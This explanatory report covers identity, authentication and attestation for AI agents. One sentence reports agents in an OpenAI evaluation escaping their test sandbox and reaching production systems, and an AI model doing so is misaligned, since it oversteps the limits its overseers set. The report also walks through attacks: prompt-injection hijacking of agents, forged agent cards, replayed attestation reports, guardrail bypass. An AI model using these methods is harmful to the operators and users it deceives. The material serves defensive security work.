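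Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and message each other. The security company Wiz found within minutes of browsing the site that anyone on the internet could read and change its database (*Hacking Moltbook*). The database held access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents. An outsider could use an agent's token to post and send messages under that agent's name and reputation.

An outsider could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. An attacker could have used this to put instructions in front of thousands of agents without taking over any account. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and a person could post as an agent with a simple web request.

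Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer on 31 January 2026, and a series of fixes closed the database a little over three hours later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. This is weak reassurance, because another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same hole independently, so others could have too. Closing the database also would not have cancelled any tokens already copied.

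**Cloud platforms.** *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported a flaw in Google's AI platform that let one compromised agent take over every other agent in the same project. An attacker needed only a single edit permission to begin.

In October, researchers at Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar takeover on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, starting with one prompt injection against a publicly accessible agent. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) attributes the spread largely to default permissions, which let each agent read, change and delete the others in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations and alter the agents' long-term memory. Every affected agent would have kept its name and its place in the customer's account.

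### How people discovered the attacks

| Attack | What still looked genuine | Known signs | Time until access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Valid tokens for an approved application | Unusual network addresses and program names; the first sign is not public | 12 days for Salesforce, about 19 for email |
| postmark-mcp | A familiar name and a tool that worked | A change in the package's behaviour | Removed from npm, but installed copies kept working |
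| Cline | The official account and an unchanged main program | An unusual publisher and no provenance record | About 8 hours |
| ambient-code | A file that the reviewer normally trusts | The reviewer recognised the instructions | The attacker never gained control |

In the three successful attacks, the attackers worked through the tokens, tools or installation packages of the victims' agents, so the agents themselves showed little that was unusual. Investigators found changes in code and in how requests or releases arrived, but none of the known signs came from what an agent wrote. A monitor that read only the agents' conversations would probably have missed all three attacks.

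How quickly the attacks were discovered also depended on who could inspect the evidence. StepSecurity and Koi both monitor public packages, which anyone can download and compare with earlier versions. An outside company can't do this with a private exchange between two firms' agents. None of the four attacks involved a hostile agent card or a smuggled session, but such an attack would leave traces mainly in private logs. StepSecurity and Koi also sell package monitoring, and their accounts of these discoveries don't include a false-alarm rate.

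Public cases include only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish. The detection times in the table are therefore probably shorter than those for takeovers in general, and the cases can't show how common takeovers are. More attempts are likely, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing prompt-injection tools aimed at AI agents.

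## How can an agent prove who it is?

An agent proves its identity by using a private key that nobody else should have. The investor's orchestrator can check that the key was used when it reads the research agent's card, and again when it connects to the address on the card. Both checks work only if the orchestrator can link the key to its owner.

### How A2A signs a card

An agent card is a JSON file, which stores data as text in named fields. Two JSON files can hold the same data but differ in spacing or field order. A signature covers the exact text, so even a harmless difference would make a genuine card fail the signature check. According to Ghumare, A2A has had a field for signatures since version 0.3, but only version 1.0 specified the exact steps for producing and checking them.

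Under the A2A specification, the research agent's operator signs a card as follows:

1. Remove fields that contain only default values. Required fields stay even if they are empty, and so do optional fields that the operator set deliberately.
2. Remove the signatures field, because a signature can't cover itself.
3. Put the remaining JSON into canonical form. The standard for this, RFC 8785, sorts the fields alphabetically, fixes how to write numbers and text, and drops unnecessary spaces.
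4. Write a short header with the signing algorithm and an ID for the key. The header may also give a web address where clients can fetch the public key.
5. Encode the header and the canonical card, join them, sign the result with the private key, and add the signature to the card.
6. Publish the public key at that web address, or give it to clients directly.

The client obtains the public key, repeats the first three steps on the card it received, and checks the signature against its own canonical text.

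In the specification's example, the description, the list of skills and the list of extensions are all empty. The canonical form keeps the description and the skills because they are required fields, and drops the extensions. A client that kept the empty extensions list would compute a different text and reject a genuine card. Mistakes in applying these rules can therefore cause false alarms.

| Step | Status in A2A 1.0 |
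|---|---|
| Operator signs the card | Optional |
| Operator uses the canonical form when signing | Required |
| Header gives the algorithm and key ID | Required |
| Header gives a web address for the key | Optional |
| Client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Client fetches keys over a secure connection | Recommended |
| Client keeps its own store of trusted keys | Optional |
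| Client refuses expired or revoked keys | Required |

Signing is optional, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the assurance it provides a baseline rather than a guarantee. Clients can set stricter rules for themselves. In AG2, a framework for building agents, a client that turns on verification rejects every unsigned card. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature. The client also accepts only algorithms on its own list, not whichever one the card names, and it checks cards from a registry or local cache as well as newly downloaded ones.

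### One altered card with two outcomes

Suppose the research company signs its card, and an attacker then breaks into a directory that supplies the card to clients. The attacker replaces the research agent's web address with their own and leaves the rest of the card, including the signature, unchanged. When the orchestrator computes the canonical text, it includes the wrong address, so the signature doesn't match. An AG2 client then stops before sending any request. Its error message is the same for an altered card, an unknown key and a disallowed algorithm, so the firm can't tell from the message which of these caused the failure.

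The attacker can get past this check by re-signing the altered card with their own private key and pointing the new header to a web address where they have published the matching public key. The orchestrator fetches that key and finds the signature valid, because the card hasn't changed since the attacker signed it.

An orchestrator that had stored the research company's key would reject this card. But the specification lets clients get the key either from the address in the header or from a store of trusted keys, so a client that follows the header to the attacker's key still complies with it. Lotfi and colleagues include this gap in how clients come to trust signing keys among the eleven flaws they identify in A2A. To address the related problem of false claims about skills, they propose that third parties sign the claims and that clients never trust a key address supplied by the card.

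An AG2 client accepts a card if any one of its signatures is valid, so an operator can publish signatures from both the old and new keys during key rotation. If the client also accepted keys from any address, an attacker could add their own valid signature beside the company's invalid one, and the client would accept the card.

### Authenticating a live request

Anyone can copy a public card, so a genuine card doesn't show who is answering at its address. The connection needs its own check.

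An agent's server can identify itself with a certificate, as ordinary websites do. When the orchestrator connects over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. A2A requires encryption in production and recommends that clients check the certificate. This check exposes a server that falsely claims the research company's domain, but not the attacker in the second example, who can get a valid certificate for the domain on the altered card.

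The research agent must also verify who is calling. Its card lists the login methods it accepts, and its server must authenticate every request accordingly. Clients obtain their credentials outside A2A. But the list is optional, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that A2A therefore doesn't oblige an agent to require a login.

In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates when they connect, so each learns which key the other holds without either sending a secret that someone could copy and reuse. But the identity belongs to a single connection. Otsuka and colleagues explain that if a request passes through a gateway that ends the connection and opens another, the services behind it can't see the original caller's certificate.

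OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another. Its access tokens, unlike a client's certificate, can pass through a gateway. But most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, including the attackers who stole Drift's tokens. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that bearer tokens and fixed API keys don't prove identity, and that organisations often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

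A token can be bound to a key, so that it works only with a fresh signature from a particular private key. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, does this. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar token from WIMSE, a working group of the internet standards body IETF. The agent signs the kind of request, its destination, the time and a random number. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the next signature. If Drift's tokens had worked this way, an attacker could have used stolen copies only by also gaining access to the keys.

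**Short-lived workload identities.** An agent that starts automatically must get its first credential without a person typing in a password. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, handles this by using the infrastructure to verify each program's identity. Its reference software, SPIRE, runs a small service on each machine. When a program requests an identity, SPIRE checks its user account, its cloud machine, the hash of its container image (the package it started from) and similar facts, rather than relying on the program's own claims. If these match a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. Otsuka and colleagues rate this as the most mature option for authenticating agents and report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

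*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol in which two agents send each other random challenges and check the signed replies. On each side, an isolated component holds the private key and signs the replies. A hijacked agent therefore can't reveal its key, but it can still pass the check if that component signs whatever the agent submits.

None of these methods shows which model is running or what prompt it has, beyond whatever the recorded image happens to include.

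### Linking a card to the program behind it

A firm could check an agent's card and its connection separately and still miss that the two don't match. On a shared computing cluster, for example, a hostile program might publish a copy of another agent's card. *Who's really calling?* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes how Kagenti prevents this. Kagenti is an open-source tool for managing agents on Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of programs.

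When an agent starts, Kagenti gets a SPIRE certificate for it and uses the matching key to sign its card. The signature includes the chain of certificates up to the issuing authority. Kagenti's controller checks the chain against the authorities it trusts, reads the program's identity from the certificate, and compares it with the identity allowed to serve that card. If the two identities differ, strict mode marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the program's network traffic. Audit mode only records a warning, so a firm can see how many legitimate agents would fail the check before it turns on blocking.

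Both altered cards from the earlier example fail this check, because a certificate from the attacker's own authority doesn't lead back to a trusted one. The check still misses changes made before deployment, while the company's build system is preparing the card, because the legitimate program then signs the false card with its real identity. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made at build time, to cover this case.

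### Linking a key to an organisation

Inside one company, the same team can run the certificate authority and the agents that rely on it. The investor's firm and the research company have no shared authority, so the firm needs another way to learn which key belongs to the research company.

The simplest method is for the companies to exchange keys when they sign their contract. The firm puts the research company's key in its trusted store and rejects any other key for that agent. This works well for a few long-term partners, but not when an orchestrator finds a new agent during a task.

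**Domain names.** A firm that already knows the research company's website can fetch the key from that domain. The firm has to start from the domain it knows, not from an address on an unverified card. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, identifies long-lived agents by domain name. For helpers that exist for only one task, it uses the public key itself as the identifier, so the client has nothing to look up.

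Under *AIP*, an agent's identity document is signed with the agent's own key, which is meant to reveal tampering even if an attacker takes over the domain. This works only if the client already knows the key. Otherwise, the attacker can publish a new document with a new key and a valid signature.

Domain names can also replace some of the setup between partners. Normally, each company has to register its agent with every partner's login service and keep a separate secret for each. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes an IETF draft, Client ID Metadata Documents, in which a client's identifier is a web address that holds its public keys. The partner's login service can read the keys there without registering the client first. The draft isn't finished, but the July 2026 version of MCP already recommends it for clients that aren't registered.

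The certificate authorities behind ordinary websites mostly check who controls a domain. A company's own authority can certify more useful facts, such as an agent's role, but outsiders must first decide to accept that authority. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a service receiving an agent from another organisation usually has no prior basis for accepting that organisation's authority.

**Registries.** A2A lets clients look for agents in catalogues but defines no standard registry, as Ghumare notes. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, offers an identity service that could support one. It gives each agent an identifier, a record with its public keys, and a *badge*, which is a signed credential that can contain the full A2A card. The identifier can come from a company's existing login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. A company can also issue an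 identity to itself, but then the badge shows only that the same party controls the key and the card. AGNTCY acknowledges that a client must still decide whether to trust a badge's issuer.

The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory, would work much like the internet's domain name system. An agent would register a name and receive a certificate for it. Clients would look up the name to find the agent's address and check the certificate. Such a directory helps against impostors only if its operator checks applicants. Otherwise, an attacker can register a misleading name as easily as a company can register its own.

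A decentralised identifier, or DID, points to a document listing the keys that its owner controls, and needs no central issuer. The owner can add credentials signed by others, such as a regulator's statement that the research company holds a licence. Otsuka and colleagues list several efforts to adapt DIDs to agents, including a draft with separate types for organisations, agents and self-signed identities. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an IETF draft since replaced by a newer one, lets an agent reveal some of its credentials' contents and withhold the rest. Creating a DID proves nothing about its owner, so the client relies on whoever signed the credentials.

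| Link | What the client must already trust | How an impostor could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchanged by contract | The people and channel that delivered the key | Deceive the staff who exchange keys, or steal the private key |
| Domain name | That the domain belongs to the right organisation | Use a similar domain, or break into the real site |
| Certificate authority | The authority and its checks | Deceive the authority or take it over |
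| Registry | The registry's operator and admission rules | Register a misleading entry, or alter a real one |
| Decentralised identifier | The issuers of the attached credentials | Get a credential from a careless issuer |

The first method gives the investor's firm the strongest evidence because it relies on an existing relationship. A contract also specifies who is responsible if the agent causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that A2A has no way to attach such obligations to the legal person behind an agent.

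### Passing authority through several agents

Suppose the research agent needs share prices from a data company, and the investor's subscription covers them. A2A doesn't pass the investor's identity on to the data company's agent, which sees only a connection from the research agent. A hostile agent in the middle can exploit this, as earlier attacks showed.

If the investor's orchestrator passes on the investor's own token, the research agent will look like the investor and can do everything the token allows. OAuth Token Exchange avoids this. The research agent presents the token it received along with its own credential, and a login service issues a new token that names both the investor and the agent acting for them. If the request goes through more agents, the token can list each of them. Lotfi and colleagues recommend building such a record into A2A. They also recommend limiting each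 credential to one recipient and binding it to the key of the agent that presents it, so that an agent in between can't reuse it.

Permissions should shrink at each step of delegation. If the investor allows the orchestrator to read a portfolio and fetch prices, the orchestrator might allow the research agent only to fetch prices. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service on the route verify this narrowing. Tokens with a full, verifiable chain aren't in wide use, and companies don't describe permissions in the same terms. If one company's token permits "basic market data" and another's permits "prices", a program can't tell which is narrower.

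A2A makes the comparison harder because its messages have no field for the operation the client wants, so the research agent has to infer it from ordinary text. A rule that allows fetching prices but forbids trading therefore has nothing to match when the message arrives. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation. The receiving agent would have to use this declaration only to narrow the client's existing permissions, since otherwise a client could gain new permissions by declaring them.

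AGNTCY also gives an example of a token that would combine these pieces. It names the user and two agents, and includes a key, an A2A task ID, the permitted actions and an expiry time. AGNTCY's service doesn't issue such tokens yet. Transaction Tokens, defined in a related IETF draft, carry a record of the calls made so far, but only within a single trust domain.

A verified delegation chain shows who delegated the work and what they permitted. A hostile agent in the middle of the chain can still misuse its permissions. For example, an agent authorized to fetch prices can pass on wrong ones.

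### Expiry and revocation during a long task

A research task might take several hours, longer than a cautious firm would want a token to last. If the firm withdraws permission ten minutes after issuing a one-hour token, the token may keep working for another 50 minutes unless each service checks for withdrawals. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this delay but must be renewed more often, and an attacker with a stolen refresh token, like those taken from Drift, can keep renewing them too.

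AGNTCY reduces the delay by checking its access rules at each tool call instead of fixing permissions when it issues a token. An administrator who bans a tool can stop the agent's next use of it. This is harder to arrange with an outside company because the service running the tool has to consult those rules every time.

A2A also lets an agent pause partway through a task to ask for more authority. If the research agent wants to use a paid database, it sets its task to a state meaning "authorisation required" and explains why. The orchestrator can then pause its own task and pass the request to the investor. A2A recommends sending the credential straight to the agent that needs it, through a separate secure channel, so that agents in between can't copy it.

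The companies involved decide what the approval allows. The current working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, explicitly leaves the credential's scope, validity and revocation undefined. But the draft forbids an agent from treating the pause as permission, or from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task. Lotfi and colleagues list two more flaws, both related to timing. A2A sets no time limit for a paused task, and an open stream of updates can leak data after the client loses its access.

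Revoking a card's signing key raises a similar problem. A2A forbids clients from using revoked keys, but its signing rules don't explain how a client should learn of a revocation. A2A also encourages clients to keep a copy of a card for as long as the operator specifies. A firm that checks a card only when first downloading it could therefore keep trusting a key after the operator has revoked it.

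Asking the investor to approve every new request would keep them in control, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. Attackers already exploit this by sending repeated login prompts until someone accepts one.

### Official guidance in late 2026

NIST's cybersecurity centre opened its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked companies for information that would shape a demonstration project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's main premise is that organisations should treat agents as identifiable entities rather than as anonymous programs with shared credentials. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells,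 lists some of the open questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported in November that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. By then NIST had set out its general position in *Back to the Future*. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, and recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It considers OAuth and SPIFFE a sound foundation and expects newer work such as WIMSE and Transaction Tokens to extend them. The article also announced plans for an online resource hub and further publications, so detailed instructions were still to come.

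Other authorities give similar advice. Government guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech calls for every agent to have a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges. Rules from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, described by Otsuka and colleagues, require organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, use short-lived tokens and prohibit agents from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

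The IETF's work is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues examined a draft that combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth for AI agents. The draft was an individual submission, not an agreed standard, and in April 2026 its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

### Do agents need new identity standards?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that agent identity needs a design from first principles, and that more engineering alone won't close the gaps in existing identity systems. Those systems assume a lasting subject, usually a person who logs in and approves access. But an agent may exist for a few seconds, run as thousands of copies, and change its behaviour after someone edits its prompt.

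NIST, however, traces most current problems to old mistakes, such as shared credentials, tokens that last too long and overly broad access. Existing standards address these, but companies often skip them to get an agent running quickly. The public incidents support this view. ServiceNow gave every customer the same secret, and the attackers who took Drift's tokens didn't need to exploit any weakness specific to AI.

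The case for starting again is also weak for authentication itself. SPIFFE was built for short-lived programs that run in many copies, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate it as ready for use. Copying a model's weights doesn't copy the private key of the agent that runs it. A correctly identified agent may still act against its task, but so may an employee with a valid badge, and badges aren't expected to prove good intentions.

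Existing standards fall short on delegation across companies. They lack a common description of permissions, a verifiable chain of agents, and rules for ending authority when a task ends. AGNTCY and Lotfi and colleagues both propose building these on OAuth, which suggests extending the existing standards rather than replacing them. Until companies adopt such an extension, two partners can agree on their own rules by contract, but an agent can't rely on an unfamiliar party it meets partway through a task to interpret its permissions the same way.

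AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation to argue for task-based permissions. In that evaluation, agents that were supposed to solve a benchmark escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached production systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Narrower permissions would limit what such an agent could do with its own credentials, but they wouldn't by themselves stop it from exploiting a flaw that bypasses the permission check.

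## How can an agent prove what it is running?

A valid key doesn't show the investor's firm whether the research agent still has its approved model and system prompt. The firm also can't rely on the agent's software to describe itself, because altered software can return the approved description. Remote attestation avoids this problem by having the machine's hardware sign a record of the software it loads.

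### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a machine that the machine's other software can't read or change. In the cloud, this area often holds a whole virtual machine, including an agent and everything it needs to run. The hardware holds a signing key that the machine's operator can't extract. A chain of certificates links this key to the chip's manufacturer or, in Amazon's version, to Amazon.

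The investor's firm could check the research agent as follows:

1. As the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the agent. These hashes are the *measurements*.
2. The firm sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce.
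4. The firm verifies the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with the values it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the firm sends the task.

A tampered component can't hide its own change, because an earlier component hashed it before it could run.

The nonce lets the firm confirm that the hardware signed the report after the firm asked for it. Without the nonce, the research company could pass the check on Monday, change the agent's prompt on Tuesday and send Monday's report again, and the signature would still be valid.

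A nonce doesn't stop a machine with altered software from forwarding the request to an unaltered machine and returning that machine's report. To prevent this, the protected machine can create a new key pair and include the hash of the public key in its report. The firm then encrypts the task so that it can be read only with the private key, which never leaves the machine that produced the report.

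The IETF published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023 and a standard format for the signed evidence in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies both to records of what agents do. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of trusted hardware for agents, found no attestation features in the A2A or MCP specifications, so two companies that want to check each other's agents this way have to arrange it themselves.

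Some checks called attestation are weaker. Nguyen and Husain, for example, compare an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved values inside the same program that runs the agent. The check produces no signed report, so an outside firm would have to trust that program.

### What the measurements must cover

A basic report covers only the software the machine loads at startup. An agent's behaviour also depends on files it loads later, so the measured code has to hash those files and add their hashes to the report.

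The model's weights are the largest of these files. They are usually loaded onto a graphics processor (GPU), outside the main processor's protected memory. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that protects its memory, and it supplies its own attestation report. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model, need a separate measurement because loading one can change the model's answers without changing the base weights file or its hash.

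A system prompt is easy to hash, but an agent's tools are harder to attest. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, because the hardware confirms only that the declared code ran, and that code may connect to other services as it runs. The attestation report therefore has to list the tools the agent may use. If a tool runs on another company's server, that company can change it without touching the agent's machine, so the tool needs its own attestation.

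### Omega's combined identity

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines these measurements. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and runs their models on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Giving each agent its own protected machine would be simpler, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and one server can hold only about 500.

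Omega treats agent code, models, adapters, prompts, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured them. It combines the measurements into a single *attested identity* for the whole configuration. If the research company changed only an adapter, its agent would keep its name and key but get a different attested identity.

A user starts with a one-time check of the platform. The user sends a nonce, and the AMD hardware signs a report that covers the nonce, the hash of the GPU's own report, and the hash of a new public key. After verifying the report, the user uses that key to set up an encrypted channel to the machine.

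The user then sends each task with another nonce and a policy, which is a set of rules about which tools and agents the agent may use. The first time an application runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapter and built-in policy, and stores the results. After each task, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these measurements with the stored values. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. The resulting report links each answer to a specific configuration, so the investor's firm could check a briefing before acting on it.

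Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, averaged over 100 runs. Attesting the input and answer took about 0.2 seconds. A first request that needed all four would wait about 26 seconds, while later ones could reuse most of the results. On a set of web tasks, each of the agent's turns also took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter but less isolated. These figures exclude hashing time.

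Forough and colleagues explain that Omega's agents also include their attested identity in their messages, so a peer can check an agent's configuration before working with it. Agents from different companies may run on different makes of hardware. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that lets agents on Intel and AMD machines verify each other without shared trust infrastructure.

Omega's designers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega machine that computed the answer in the stated configuration. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the network, but it assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that stores the agents and models.

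The proof covers the protocol, but the prototype doesn't yet implement the full design. It lacks the hardware privilege levels that should stop an agent from tampering with the software that measures it, and the tests ran without the measured startup. The designers estimate that adding these levels would increase response times by at most 0.03%, but nobody has timed the complete system.

### Attesting only the guardrail

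A research company may not want to show customers its agent's code and prompt. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore attest only to the guardrail, a public program that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers against safety rules.

The operator puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, and the hardware measures both. The operator then loads the private agent, which the hardware does not measure. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper. The signed report for each answer contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Because the wrapper's code is public, anyone can compute the measurement it should have.

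Jin and colleagues tested this with an OpenClaw agent on Amazon's trusted hardware. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification caught every change. These tests show that the basic checks work, but they don't show that the system can withstand a skilled attacker. Running in the protected area made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and verifying it took about 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the protected area needs much more memory.

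The same researchers warn that a valid report does not prove an agent is safe. In their tests, one guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious operator can also study the public code and find harmful answers that pass. If the wrapper has a flaw, the unmeasured agent might bypass it, for instance by running commands inside the protected area. They suggest reducing this risk by letting the operator load only prompt text, not executable code.

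A more basic problem for the investor's firm is that the research company could rewrite its agent's prompt to favour one company's shares without changing the measurement. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the protected area. The measured code specified which outside service to call, but the report couldn't show which model that service used.

| Part of the system | Does Omega's report cover it? | Does Proof-of-Guardrail's report cover it? |
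|---|---|---|
| Agent's code and prompt | Yes | No, the operator keeps them private |
| Model and adapters | Yes | No, the model runs at an outside service |
| Tools | Yes in the design, but outside services can still change | Only the wrapper's rules for calling them |
| Rules that restrict the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Question and answer | Yes | Yes |

### Mathematical proofs of what a model computed

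A company can also prove which model produced an answer without asking anyone to trust its hardware. It publishes a commitment, a short digest that ties it to a specific set of weights. With each answer, it then sends a cryptographic proof that those weights, applied to this input, give this output. If a routing service secretly substituted a different model to save money, an example from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the substitute's answers would fail the check.

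*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of many terms. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a claimed total without adding up the terms. The two sides work in rounds. The prover supplies a short polynomial that must agree with the current claim, and the verifier picks a random number that turns it into a smaller claim for the next round. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A prover with a false total has almost no chance of answering every challenge correctly. For operations that aren't sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

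These proofs take a lot of computation because they have to account for every intermediate value, using exact arithmetic that AI hardware wasn't built for. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve.

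| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 32 billion parameters | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| What one proof checks | Every token of a reply, how the model chose it, and where the reply ended | By default, one token |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second |
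| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the model's weights | No | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Overhead this high might be acceptable for one important briefing, but an agent may call its model many times during a single task.

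Each system also has limits. Sable's proofs reveal a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve doesn't check how the model picks among likely tokens. It also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so a briefing could lose its final paragraph of warnings and still pass. FlashProve can prove only a limited number of batches for each commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-on design for commercial services, would remove that limit.

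Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers, because on ordinary hardware tiny rounding differences can change a model's output from one run to the next. For one 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's whole-number version gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. The proof applies only if the company serves the whole-number version, so its customers have to accept any loss of quality.

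A proof of this kind covers only the model's computation. It can show that a certain model wrote the briefing from a certain input, but not that the harness copied the web pages into that input faithfully or used the approved search tool. Attestation can cover the harness with much less overhead, but the firm then has to trust the hardware.

Other methods check the model with less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the company commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. A single check can also miss an error outside the sampled path.

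Another option is to have other parties repeat the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes in which a company leaves a deposit and publishes its answer, which others then have a limited time to dispute. In a dispute, both sides reveal their state halfway through the computation, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on until they disagree about a single step. A referee repeats that step, and the party that got it wrong loses its deposit. This requires a way to handle harmless rounding differences and an honest challenger who has the weights, which rules out most closed models.

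### Knowing what an approved hash stands for

A matching hash shows that the research agent is running the approved configuration, but the firm needs another reason to believe the configuration is good. If the software is open source, the firm can read it, build it and compute the hash itself. Otherwise, it has to take the hash from the research company, which doesn't help if the agent was malicious from the start. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training will pass attestation and still produce manipulated answers.

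An independent auditor could inspect the private configuration and sign its hash, but the firm would then be relying on the auditor's judgement. Reproducible builds and records of how a model was trained would make that judgement easier to check. Someone would also have to review each legitimate update before the firm could accept its new hash.

### Changes after the check

A nonce proves that a report is recent, but an attacker can break into the agent a minute later. Bodea and colleagues state that Omega doesn't defend components compromised after validation. Requesting a report for every task shortens the time between checks, but an attacker can still break in between them. Omega produces repeated reports quickly by reusing stored measurements, so these reports depend on Omega's isolation to keep the running software unchanged.

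An operator can also restore an old copy of an agent's memory. The agent might then act on instructions that the user has since withdrawn. Systems that measure only code would not detect the change, because the code would still match its hash. Omega numbers the entries in each agent's saved memory and uses a protected counter to detect old copies.

### Injected instructions

A hijacked agent passes attestation, as it does other configuration checks. One response is to also attest the rules that limit the agent. Omega, for example, checks every tool call and every message to another agent against a policy. The agent can't control these checks, and Omega's reports show which policy was in force.

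The Omega paper tested five kinds of injected instruction on an agent running GPT OSS 120B. The agent took a forbidden action in 90% to 100% of tests without a policy and in none with one, although for one kind of attack this depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The agent made the correct tool call in 81% of tasks under attack, compared with 99% without an attack.

The designers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so the results show that the enforcement works but not that a firm would think of the right rules in advance. A policy also can't block harm done through permitted actions. If text on a web page led the research agent to write a biased briefing, every tool call could be permitted and the attestation would still be valid. *Attestation is All You Need* proposes attesting whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job, which means judging its behaviour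 as well as its software.

### Trusting the hardware

Published attacks on trusted hardware have recovered secret keys and other data the hardware was supposed to protect. An attacker with a working attestation key could sign a report for any configuration. A verifier can reduce the risk by checking the firmware version and patch level in the report and refusing machines with known flaws, but this doesn't help against undisclosed flaws.

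Who has physical access to the machine also matters. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. If the research company owns the server, it is best placed to carry out these attacks, yet it is also the party the firm wants to check. A server rented from a large cloud provider is safer because the research company can't open it, but the firm then has to trust the provider. Allen and colleagues conclude that trusted hardware is suitable only when the parties can accept such assumptions. Cryptographic proofs avoid these assumptions but require much more computation.

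### Attestation through a chain of agents

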